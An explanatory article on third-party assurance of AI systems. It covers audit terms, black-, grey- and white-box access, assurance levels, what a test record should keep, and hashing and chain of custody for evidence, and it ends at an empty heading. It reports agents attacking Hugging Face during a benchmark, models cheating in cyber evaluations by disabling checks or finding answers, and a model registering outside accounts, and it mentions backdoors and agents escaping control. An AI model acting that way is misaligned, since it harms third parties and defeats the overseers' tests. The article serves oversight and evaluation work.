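# Preserving and protecting evidence in third-party AI assurance

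## What is third-party AI assurance, and what evidence does it rest on?

In third-party AI assurance, an outside body examines an AI system or its developer so that other people can judge how far to rely on the developer's claims. The idea comes from accounting, where investors who cannot inspect a company's books rely on an independent accountant who can. Users, insurers and regulators of AI are in much the same position. Developers keep their models' weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does), training methods and internal logs secret, partly for commercial reasons and partly because thieves or attackers could use them. An outside assessor sees some of this material and publishes a conclusion, but most people who read the conclusion never see the material.

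Writers on AI assurance do not yet agree on what "assurance" and "audit" mean. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) say that an audit examines a system's outcomes, usually after release, to find where it breaks rules. Assurance, in their usage, also covers the process that produced the system, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define "audit" much more broadly: a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Such an audit can combine verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, with evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or a company. The two groups differ more in terminology than in practice, since both want assessors to examine the organisation as well as the model. "Assurance"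 is the safer general term, because much outside work on AI has fallen short of what "audit" implies. For example, METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, says in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, and should not be called an audit.

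The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Most of the groups that Anthropic and OpenAI turned to in autumn 2026 are non-profits, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. Commercial firms also take part. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI later signed agreements with four assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

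The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, lists reasons for developers to use third-party assessors: confirmation (checking the developer's own tests), robustness (examining the same safety claims by different methods) and supplementation (providing expertise or staff the developer lacks). Supplementation may make a model safer, but it gives outsiders little assurance, because the assessor is helping with the developer's work and nobody is checking it.

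### Tests, investigations and audits

One assessor may do several kinds of work. For example, METR lists a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, risk assessments and incident investigations among its work. These use different evidence, so different things can go wrong with it.

A model test measures what a system can do or tends to do. The assessor gives the system questions or scenarios and studies the responses. The evidence consists of prompts, scores and transcripts. A transcript records the inputs, outputs and tool calls (commands the model issues to other software) from one model run and, where the developer shares it, the model's written reasoning. The assessor produces most of this evidence and can produce more if there is time, but often there isn't. NPR found that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra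 model before release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such work, gives 20 business days as the time an independent evaluation often needs. Short tests can still find real failures, but finding none is weaker evidence because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour an assessor elicits is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

Most of the evidence for an incident investigation exists before the assessor arrives, and the developer holds it. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) rests on about 1,300 transcripts, a copy of a message board on which the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.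 The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. METR had earlier asked to be able to run it, and for complete transcripts and staff interviews, in a list of requirements that The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised. Without the model, an investigator can reconstruct what the agents did but cannot test an explanation of their behaviour by putting them in a similar situation again.

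An organisational audit examines whether the company as a whole manages risk the way it claims to. Its evidence includes model tests, meeting minutes, release checklists, incident reports, records of computing use and interviews. The audit is this broad to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an assessor mistakes a correct finding about one part for a finding about the whole. For example, a company's flagship product may be well controlled while a riskier internal model goes unexamined. Or the product may be secure while the servers that store its weights are not, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards.

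Kim and colleagues tried a combined method on a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and a tool for allocating housing assistance in a public agency. They interviewed the people responsible for each stage of a system's life and analysed data, models and experimental results. They assume, as a widely accepted premise, that design and governance shape how a system later behaves, and they do not try to show that a good process causes good outcomes. An audit that finds little besides orderly records depends heavily on that assumption. This kind of work has barely begun at the leading AI companies. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedent for outside assessment of such a company's risk culture or internal processes. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published later that year, was a partial step. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal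 models and review non-public evidence about the risk of agents escaping control.

### The kinds of evidence

Outputs and transcripts document behaviour directly, and assessors use them more than any other evidence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that raw chain of thought, the model's unedited written reasoning, can help an assessor distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or underperforms. Assessors can also use weights and internal states, such as activations (the intermediate values a network computes as it processes an input), to search for behaviour that never appeared in the outputs.

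Other evidence concerns how the company built the system and how it runs it. Logs record what systems and their operators did over time. Some track computing hardware, and an assessor who compares declared use with logged use may discover an undisclosed training run. Training data can help show what a model may have learned. Developers can disclose the data in more or less detail, from listing excluded topics to allowing controlled queries of the dataset itself. Internal documents include decision logs and safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. Interviews help an assessor find out whether people work as the documents describe.

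A written representation, which is a signed statement by the company that something is true, is among the weakest forms of evidence. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement gives the company a reason to be careful, because someone has signed it, but it gives the assessor no way to check the claim.

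### What each level of access can test

Assessors describe their access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. They can test a claim that the model refuses a given set of requests for malware by sending the requests and counting the refusals. But they cannot try enough of the possible inputs to rule out a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for this purpose.

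Grey-box access lets an assessor see some of a model's internals. These might include log-probabilities, which express how likely the model is to produce each possible next fragment of text. If a developer claims that its model almost never gives a certain dangerous answer, the assessor can use log-probabilities to estimate the answer's probability directly, whereas confirming the claim by sampling would take a great many runs. With only partial access, the assessor still cannot rule out that the model is asserting something it internally represents as false, because the relevant signals may be in components the assessor cannot see.

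White-box access gives assessors full access to a model's weights, architecture and activations. They can look for internal representations associated with lying, or alter internal states to draw out behaviour that ordinary prompts miss. This lets them at least investigate a claim about hidden deception, within the limits of current methods. But complete access to one model does not reveal whether the company has secretly trained another, so assessors need records of computing use to check that.

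Researchers define these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count raw chain of thought as black-box access. Brundage and colleagues define it as grey-box, although their lowest assurance level pairs it with black-box access. They also put custom fine-tuning (further training on material that the assessor chooses) in a separate "outside-the-box" category with source code, training data and company documents. Charnock and colleagues divide it between grey-box and white-box. A report that mentions only "black-box access" doesn't show whether the assessor read the model's reasoning, which can determine how much weight the finding deserves. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

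### AI Assurance Levels

How much confidence an audit supports depends partly on the assessor's access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which also account for how long the work lasts and how much the assessor accepts on the company's word.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several model versions, with reasoning; a few internal documents; company statements | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment |
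| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in unsampled areas; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware supply chains |
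| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; several independent teams; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The main difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-2 and below, an assessor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but has to assume that the company is not actively lying. A level describes confidence in an audit's conclusions, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

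The authors very loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They concede that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other industries. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so people who would apply the scale helped write it. The scale also fits some work badly. For example, METR's Hugging Face investigation had raw reasoning and staff interviews, but only six days on OpenAI's premises and a scope of seven agreed questions.

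### Three aims in conflict

At every level, assurance aims to keep evidence intact, keep it confidential, and let others check the conclusion. Each aim is hard to achieve even on its own. Developers sometimes update a model during a test, or substitute a weaker version when their servers are overloaded, so the results come from a mixture of systems. The files an assessor needs could also help a competitor copy a model or an attacker get around its safeguards, and privacy law and export controls restrict some of the material. The Frontier Model Forum says that replication may require a near-identical model version and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubrics, and that perfect reproduction may be infeasible where the techniques would reveal sensitive information.

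The Hugging Face investigation provides an example of the conflict. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 snippets of raw chain of thought. The agents' own reasoning is about the most direct evidence there is of why they joined an attack, but developers often treat it as a trade secret. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to 30 raw snippets. METR paraphrased others in curly braces, with angle brackets around passages whose meaning it was unsure of. Readers of the public version cannot check these paraphrases against the originals.

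Assessors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them, either on purpose or by accidentally letting them into the training data. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data. They want secure test environments that prevent the developer from observing the tests and the assessor from taking the developer's confidential information. Hidden tests remain useful for the next model and for comparisons between companies, but secrecy also makes results harder for outsiders to check. Many evaluations depend on proprietary prompts and set-ups that assessors do not fully document, so an outsider who obtained the model would often still be unable to repeat the test.

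## What must be kept so that a finding can be checked later?

An assessor who has to keep a test secret can still record it fully enough for someone with permission to check it later. The assessor has to make that record during the test, because much of what it describes will soon be gone. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives third-party evaluators detailed guidance on what to keep. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union wrote it. The document formally covers only automated tests of models, in which software or another model marks the answers. The network leaves tests of agents, which produce longer and messier records, largely to other guidance, but notes that many of the same practices apply.

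### A setup error in a cyber test

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had hardened against attack. The models started on a separate machine with a connection to the network but no login details. They had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and AISI had planted no route to it. Both models succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

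AISI had meant the models to break in from outside, but a router it had misconfigured let them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first taking over any outward-facing machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise".

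The test is still strong evidence that the models can take over a well-defended network once they have a foothold inside it, but the error makes it much weaker evidence that they can get that foothold. A perfect score looks the same from either starting point, so detecting the error requires a record of how the network was set up and what the models did in it. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

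AISI also disclosed choices it had made on purpose. It had disabled the models' safeguards, used software patches from before September 2026, and turned off a Windows protection that worked badly with the simulation's nested virtual machines. No security team was watching the network. Each of these choices limits the finding. For example, an attack that relied on a flaw patched in September would fail on an up-to-date network.

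### What goes into the record

The record should first identify the exact model tested. A product name is not enough, because a developer may give an assessor one checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) and a different one a few weeks later. AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one completed a 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the older one in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, that difference could be due to chance, but the newer checkpoint also completed an industrial simulation that no earlier model had. A reader who knows only the product name may therefore misjudge what the tested checkpoint could do.

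The assessor should also record which company ran the model and with what settings. Providers sometimes store the weights at lower precision to save money, or limit how much text the model can take in, and either can lower a score. Without this record, a later reader may blame the model for a low score that the provider's settings caused. The network suggests comparing early results with published scores and investigating large differences.

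The system prompt, which is the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request, must be kept word for word because it can change what a finding means. Suppose a model deletes a file it should have left alone. If the system prompt told it to free up disk space at any cost, the model was following a bad instruction, but the finding is more worrying if the prompt did not mention disk space.

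Assessors need to record whether the safety filters were on or off, and any attempts to get around them. Tests with the filters off show what a model can do, and tests with them on show what an ordinary user could get from it. Without this record, a reader can't tell whether a model scored low because it couldn't do the task or because it refused.

The same goes for tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model issue commands and feeds the results back to it. Internet access should be recorded separately. OpenAI has described a cyber test by AISI in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, registered accounts with outside networking providers. A configuration mistake at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, gave models internet access during evaluations, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). If an assessor can't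 tell which runs such a mistake affected, the only safe course is to discard all of them.

The record should include sampling settings such as temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. It should also include the reasoning effort, where this is adjustable, because higher effort usually improves results. Limits on time and computing should be recorded too, because AISI has shown that raising them changes how capable an agent appears. According to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI said that it might succeed with more time, more computing or a different configuration.

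The number of attempts can matter even more. Evaluators often report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of solving the task is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in ten therefore scores 10% with one attempt and about 65% with ten. Both figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know *k* will think they came from two models of very different ability.

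Full transcripts show how a model got its score. A model may search for the answers online, disable a check that it is failing or find a solution file left in the test environment. A table of scores would show all of these as successes. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But transcripts can be far too long to read in full. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens (fragments of text). AISI has released tools to help reviewers find the passages that matter, and the network wants evaluators to check such automated searches against human judgements on a sample.

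If another model marks the answers, the assessor needs to keep a record of that model's version, its instructions and its verdicts, as well as the scoring code. An automated judge may make the same mistake hundreds of times, such as counting a complete answer as a refusal because it opens with an apology. A reader who has only the totals can't detect this.

The record should include failed and excluded runs, with the reason for each exclusion. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in 11 of 11 completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Excluding that run is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would only lower the success rate from 100% to 92%. In a closer case, though, an assessor could change the conclusion by deciding afterwards which runs were faulty. Keeping the partial transcript and error log lets someone else check that decision. The network also recommends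 labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, so that nobody later mistakes an earlier run for a final one.

Timestamps let a later reviewer match runs to events that the assessor did not know about at the time, such as an outage or an unannounced model update. If a developer discloses in June that it changed a model on 12 March, the assessor can tell whether each result came before or after the change.

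### Writing the plan first

The last item, a list of deviations from the plan, is useful only if evaluators made a plan beforehand. In pre-registration, researchers write down their questions and methods before collecting data. The network considers this best practice and describes a demanding version, in which evaluators review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model. Preparing this way also saves time when a developer allows only a few days of access.

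Planning ahead matters because testers have many chances to fool themselves. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and an assessor tries ten equally good prompts. The scores will vary by chance, and the highest of the ten will be about 58% on average. An assessor who reports only that score overstates the model's ability by about eight points without falsifying anything.

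To avoid this, the network advises evaluators to adjust their prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results from another. As a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the questions are used for adjustment and 20–30% for the final test, with a handful set aside for early exploration. Evaluators should also keep the settings they tried and discarded, so that a reviewer can see how hard they worked to get the model's best performance. This matters most when the finding is that a model cannot do something dangerous.

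The plan should also state when testing will stop. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps testing where estimates are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. Such a rule is much safer than stopping when the result looks right.

A public pre-registration plan might reveal the test to the developer, so the assessor may have to deposit the plan privately or publish only a cryptographic commitment to it. Pre-registration also does not suit every kind of work, because investigators often learn what to ask by reading the evidence. In those cases, they should record the date of each change of direction and the reason for it.

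### Why AI evidence decays

A financial auditor who doubts a figure can usually go back to the invoice, but an AI assessor may be unable to go back to the model they tested, because developers update hosted models and eventually withdraw them, and the assessor has no copy of the weights. Providers also differ in how long they keep data, so an assessor who relies on a provider's logs may find them deleted. It is safest to copy the logs as each run ends, although sensitive transcripts are a security risk for as long as anyone holds them.

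Even an unchanged model may not give the same answer twice. Random sampling is one cause, but setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. Providers process requests from many users in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the rounding in the model's calculations. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may change. The effect is greater for an agent, because one different command can change the rest of the run.

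A conclusion can also go out of date while the evidence for it remains intact. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For a model test, the conditions might be a particular checkpoint with a particular filter switched on. The configuration record is therefore also needed to tell whether a condition has changed.

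### Can assessors use retired models?

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible in principle to rerun an old test. But the promise gives outside assessors no right to run a stored model. It also may not cover the version they tested, because assessors often test checkpoints that the developer changes before release.

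An assessor who cannot run the model has to rely mainly on saved records, as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation. An access agreement could address this by committing the developer to keep the tested checkpoint for a fixed period and to run it again if the assessor, or a reviewer whom both sides accept, asks. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but an assessor who runs it independently may introduce errors, so the record still has to include the serving software and its settings.

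### Rerunning, rescoring and reviewing

One way to check a finding is to rerun the test, which requires the same model, prompts, tools, settings, budget and test environment. For Zero Energy, the environment is by far the hardest of these to replace. Successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of $168, whereas AISI spent five months building and securing the network. If an assessor keeps the transcripts but dismantles the simulation, a rerun becomes impractical even if the model is still available.

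Because outputs vary, a rerun should produce a similar success rate but not necessarily the same words. How close the two rates should be depends on the size of the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second run that scored 78% would not cast doubt on the first.

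A reviewer can rescore saved transcripts after the model is no longer available, perhaps with a stricter definition of success. Rescoring can reveal marking errors and cheating, but it can't show whether the model would have behaved differently with a better prompt. The reviewer needs complete transcripts, the answer key or marking guide, and the scoring code. They may also need the judge that scored the transcripts, which is often a hosted model and can also be withdrawn. An assessor can avoid depending on a hosted judge by using one with open weights and keeping a copy, or by having people mark a sample and saving their verdicts.

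Even if every transcript and score is sound, the conclusion may not follow from them. To check whether it does, a reviewer needs to know why the assessor took these tasks to represent the risk in question, why the assessor excluded certain runs, and what evidence went against the conclusion. The transcripts don't contain this information, so a reviewer can examine it only if the assessor kept working papers.

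Few assessors can afford to keep perfect records, and the network leaves open which items they should put first when money is short. They should probably start by saving transcripts and noting settings, because they can't recover these later, whereas they can still improve scoring code or write up their reasoning in more detail.

### Lessons from accounting and forensics

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees auditors of companies listed in the United States, and its standard *AS 1215* sets rules for their working papers. The central test is whether an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work could understand what the team did, when, what it found and what it concluded, and could tell who did the work and who reviewed it. The PCAOB looked to a similar test in the rules for US government audits when it drafted the standard. An amended version takes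 effect on 15 December 2026.

An AI assessor could test whether a file is complete by giving it to a colleague who knows the field but took no part in the project. If the colleague has to ask which checkpoint the team used or why 12 runs are missing, the file is incomplete. Under AS 1215, an oral explanation can clarify written evidence but is not enough on its own to show that the work took place. A similarly strict rule would suit AI testing, where small teams work quickly and people change employers.

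Several of the standard's other rules transfer well. Auditors must keep information that contradicts their conclusions on significant matters, and a team member who disagrees with a conclusion should put the disagreement in the file. Auditors must document results that call for a significant change to the planned procedures. They must also describe the items they inspected in enough detail for someone else to find them. The standard's example is a sample that starts with invoice number 452 and takes every 40th invoice after that. An assessor who reads 50 of 1,000 transcripts could describe the selection the same way.

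Auditors have 14 days after the report comes out to assemble the final file. The limit used to be 45 days, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). After the deadline, they may not delete anything from the file. They may add to it, but each addition needs a date, a name and a reason. Without these rules, an auditor whose conclusion was challenged could quietly improve the evidence for it.

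AS 1215 assumes that evidence can be put in a file. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), an international standard usually known as ISO/IEC 27037, covers how to get it there intact. BSI, the British standards body, lists it as current but under review. It was written for hard drives, phones and cameras, but its four steps also apply to AI tests. Identification means finding where the evidence is, which might include the assessor's computer, the developer's servers and the test environment. Collection means taking the physical devices, which is rarely possible with a hosted model. Acquisition means copying the data, and preservation means protecting the copy's integrity with the help of custody records and cryptographic hashes.

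The standard defines volatile data as data that changes easily or disappears, such as the contents of a computer's working memory. In an AI test, this includes an agent's temporary files and the model's activations, which are normally lost unless someone chooses to save them. The standard defines spoliation as making *or allowing* a change that reduces the value of evidence. The change need not be deliberate. Under this definition, an assessor spoils evidence by letting a provider's logs expire, as well as by overwriting them by mistake.

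ISO/IEC 27037 also distinguishes repeatability, getting the same results in the same environment, from reproducibility, getting them in a different one. Copying a hard drive can meet either definition exactly, but a model test usually can't, so assessors have to settle for results that agree within the statistical uncertainty. The standard doesn't cover the analysis of evidence. Following it can help an assessor show that a transcript is a faithful copy, but not that they interpreted it correctly, so they would also need something like AS 1215.

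### A worked record

In this invented example, a developer claims that its model, Heron 3, complies with fewer than 5% of requests for help with fraud. The assessor's headline figure is 3.1%, but the rest of the record shows that the evidence is too weak to confirm the claim.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | Approved 2 March, before access began: 60 unseen requests, five attempts each, 300 runs in total |
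| Model | Heron 3, checkpoint of 28 February, hosted by the developer; version label checked before and after each batch |
| Prompts | Developer's standard system prompt, full text on file; all 60 requests on file, restricted |
| Safeguards | Input and output filters on; no attempts to bypass them |
| Tools and scaffolding | None; one request and one reply per run; no internet access |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0; high reasoning effort; limit of 8,000 tokens per reply |
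| Timing | 9 March, 13:00 to 17:40 UTC; start and end time logged for every run |
| Transcripts | All 300, including six partial ones; the developer did not share the model's reasoning |
| Scoring | Open-weight judge model, copy on file with its instructions and verdicts; two people checked 50 verdicts |
| Excluded runs | Six, after a server fault between 14:10 and 14:25; error logs on file |
| Deviation | On 10 March the team rewrote the judge's instructions after the human check found errors, then rescored every run; compliant replies fell from 12 to 9; both sets of verdicts on file |
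| Result | 9 of 294 runs, or 3.1%; 95% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.7%, probably too narrow because each request ran five times |
| Contrary evidence | One reviewer would also count partial help as compliance, which gives 17 of 294, or 5.8%; if all six excluded runs had been compliant, the main result would be 15 of 300, or exactly 5% |
| Conclusion | Consistent with the developer's claim but does not confirm it; applies only to this checkpoint with these filters |
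| Later checks | Rerun possible until the developer withdraws the checkpoint on 30 September; rescoring possible for as long as the file exists |
| Sign-off | Names of the tester and the reviewer, with dates; file closed 24 March; later additions dated and explained |

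## How can an assessor show that evidence is unaltered and complete?

Even with a record as full as the one for Heron 3, a sceptical reader may suspect that someone changed a transcript after the test or left out runs that went badly. Cryptography can largely settle whether a transcript has changed, but it can't reveal a run that nobody recorded. Checking for omissions usually requires a separate record made by someone else.

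### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of a transcript gives a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. To check a transcript, a reviewer hashes it again and compares the result with the hash from the day of the test.

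A matching hash shows that a file is unaltered only if nobody who might change the file can also change the original hash. In *Digital Evidence Preservation*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guttman, White and Walraven (2022) warn that someone who controls both can alter the file, hash it again and overwrite the old value. They say that emailing the hash to someone else can be enough to prevent this, as long as nobody with access to the evidence can alter the message. They also prefer newer algorithms to MD5 and SHA-1, because a forger can prepare two versions of a file that share an MD5 or SHA-1 hash.

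A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a file. The assessor generates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Signing software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the file. An outsider who alters a transcript can recalculate its hash but can't produce a valid new signature. But the assessor can, so a signature alone doesn't stop it from rewriting its own evidence and signing it again with a false date.

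Trusted timestamps make such backdating detectable. Under RFC 3161, an internet specification, the assessor sends a hash of the file to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. The service never sees the file. The timestamp shows that the file existed in this form by that time, although the assessor could have written it much earlier.

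An assessor can also record a hash in a public blockchain, one of the alternatives that *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) discusses. Guttman and colleagues think blockchains involve too much overhead for most evidence units, but they object mainly to the work of running one, which an assessor avoids by using an existing service.

### Chained logs and Merkle trees

A long test produces a stream of events, and someone might delete or reorder entries without changing any of the others. A hash-chained log makes this detectable. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each row contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which software calculates as follows:

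hash of row *i* = SHA-256(hash of row *i* − 1, *i*, content of row *i*)

If someone edits row 40, its hash no longer matches. If they recalculate that hash, row 41 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone who controls the whole log can easily rewrite all the later rows, so the log's owner has to copy the latest hash to an outside location at intervals. Rows added since the last copy can still be rewritten without detection, so hourly copies leave at most an hour's entries at risk.

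The same design lets an operator delete sensitive text without breaking the chain. The hashes cover a fingerprint of the content instead of the stored text, so a reviewer can still verify the log after the text is deleted. They can confirm that an event took place but can no longer read the details.

A reviewer needs every row to check a simple chain, but a Merkle tree lets them check one entry without seeing the rest. Suppose an assessor has 1,024 transcripts. Software hashes each transcript, then hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs, which leaves 512. It repeats the pairing to get 256, then 128, and after ten rounds in total a single hash remains, called the root, which the assessor publishes.

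Suppose the assessor later wants to prove to a regulator that one transcript was among the 1,024. They hand over the transcript, its position and the neighbouring hash at each of the ten levels. The regulator hashes the transcript, combines the result with the first neighbouring hash, hashes the pair and continues up the tree. If the final result equals the published root, the transcript was in the original set. The proof consists of ten 32-byte hashes, or 320 bytes, and contains no other transcript. Doubling the number of transcripts adds one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of 3 KB.

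Merkle trees already protect the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs for these certificates and a way to prove that entries have only been added to a log. In its example, a log grows from three entries to seven, and four hashes can show that the first three are unchanged. An assessor who publishes a root each evening could show the same way that Tuesday's file still contains all of Monday's runs.

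Laurie and colleagues also warn that a dishonest log operator can show different people different versions of the log, each of which would pass every check. Readers can catch this only by comparing roots, so an assessor should publish each root in one place where everyone sees the same value.

### Committing to a secret document

An assessor can pre-register a test plan while keeping it secret by publishing a commitment, which is a hash of the plan. If they publish the hash in March and the plan in June, anyone can then use the hash to check that the plan hasn't changed.

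A plain hash doesn't hide a document whose content people can guess. If the document contains only the word "pass" or "fail", a reader can hash both words and see which one matches. An answer key for ten questions with four options each has 4^10, or about a million, possible versions, and an ordinary computer can try them all in seconds. The assessor therefore adds a long random value to the document before hashing it and keeps that value secret until revealing the document. With 32 random bytes, there are far too many combinations to try. The assessor must store the random value as carefully as the document, because without it nobody can check the commitment.

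A Merkle proof can also reveal what a neighbouring transcript says. The lowest hash in the proof is that transcript's hash, so if the transcript is a short stock refusal, a reader could guess the wording and check the guess by hashing it. Each transcript needs to be hashed with its own random value, because revealing a shared one would expose all the others to the same guessing.

A dishonest assessor could also commit to ten different predictions and reveal only the one that came true. A numbered public list of every commitment exposes this. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept such a list for *Hearsay*, a study of the records that AI agents leave. They recorded 59 predictions before their later experiments, and reported the 14 that failed as well as the 45 that held.

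### Chain of custody

These methods protect a file only after someone hashes it. Before then, whoever has the file can change it undetected, so Guttman and colleagues advise hashing evidence as close to collection as possible. A chain of custody records who had the evidence at each stage and what they did with it.

FindLaw's *Audit and Chain of Custody*, written for legal disputes, recommends dividing the work among three teams. The first collects the evidence and documents how it did so, the second logs it and keeps it safe, and the third copies, hashes and analyses it. As a result, the people whose reputations depend on the conclusion don't control the only copy of the evidence.

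Analysts should work on copies because their tools may add labels, convert formats or damage a file. Guttman and colleagues note that a digital copy with a matching hash is identical to the original, so it is just as good as evidence. They recommend keeping evidence on a system that has individual logins, records each access and is not connected to the internet, with a backup at another site. An unpowered solid-state drive may start losing data within a year, so the choice of storage medium also matters.

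NIST publishes an example of a custody form. For the invented Heron 3 test, the entries might look like this:

| Time (UTC) | Who | Action | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March, 13:00 to 17:40 | Tester | Capture software saves and hashes each transcript as its run ends | 300 files, 300 hashes |
| 9 March, 17:45 | Tester | Builds a Merkle tree and sends the root to a timestamping service | Timestamp on file |
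| 9 March, 18:05 | Custodian | Takes over the originals, stores them offline and makes a backup | Root matches |
| 10 March, 09:10 | Custodian | Gives the analyst a working copy | Root matches |
| 10 March, 16:30 | Analyst | Returns the new scores as separate files | Custodian hashes and timestamps them |
| 24 March, 11:00 | Reviewer | Recalculates the root from the originals before the file closes | Root matches the one in the report |

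A two-person team can't separate the roles this fully, but it can still send the root to an outsider on the day of the test.

If a file's hash doesn't match, someone may have tampered with the file, but a disk fault that flips one bit also causes a mismatch. The custodian can restore the file from a backup whose hash matches. Hashing a large file in blocks limits the doubt to the block with the fault.

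When the developer supplies the evidence, the assessor does not control the early part of the chain of custody. The assessor can ask who exported the files, what search they ran and what they filtered out. The assessor can also hash the files on arrival, but the hash can reveal only changes made after that.

### Why an intact record can still be wrong

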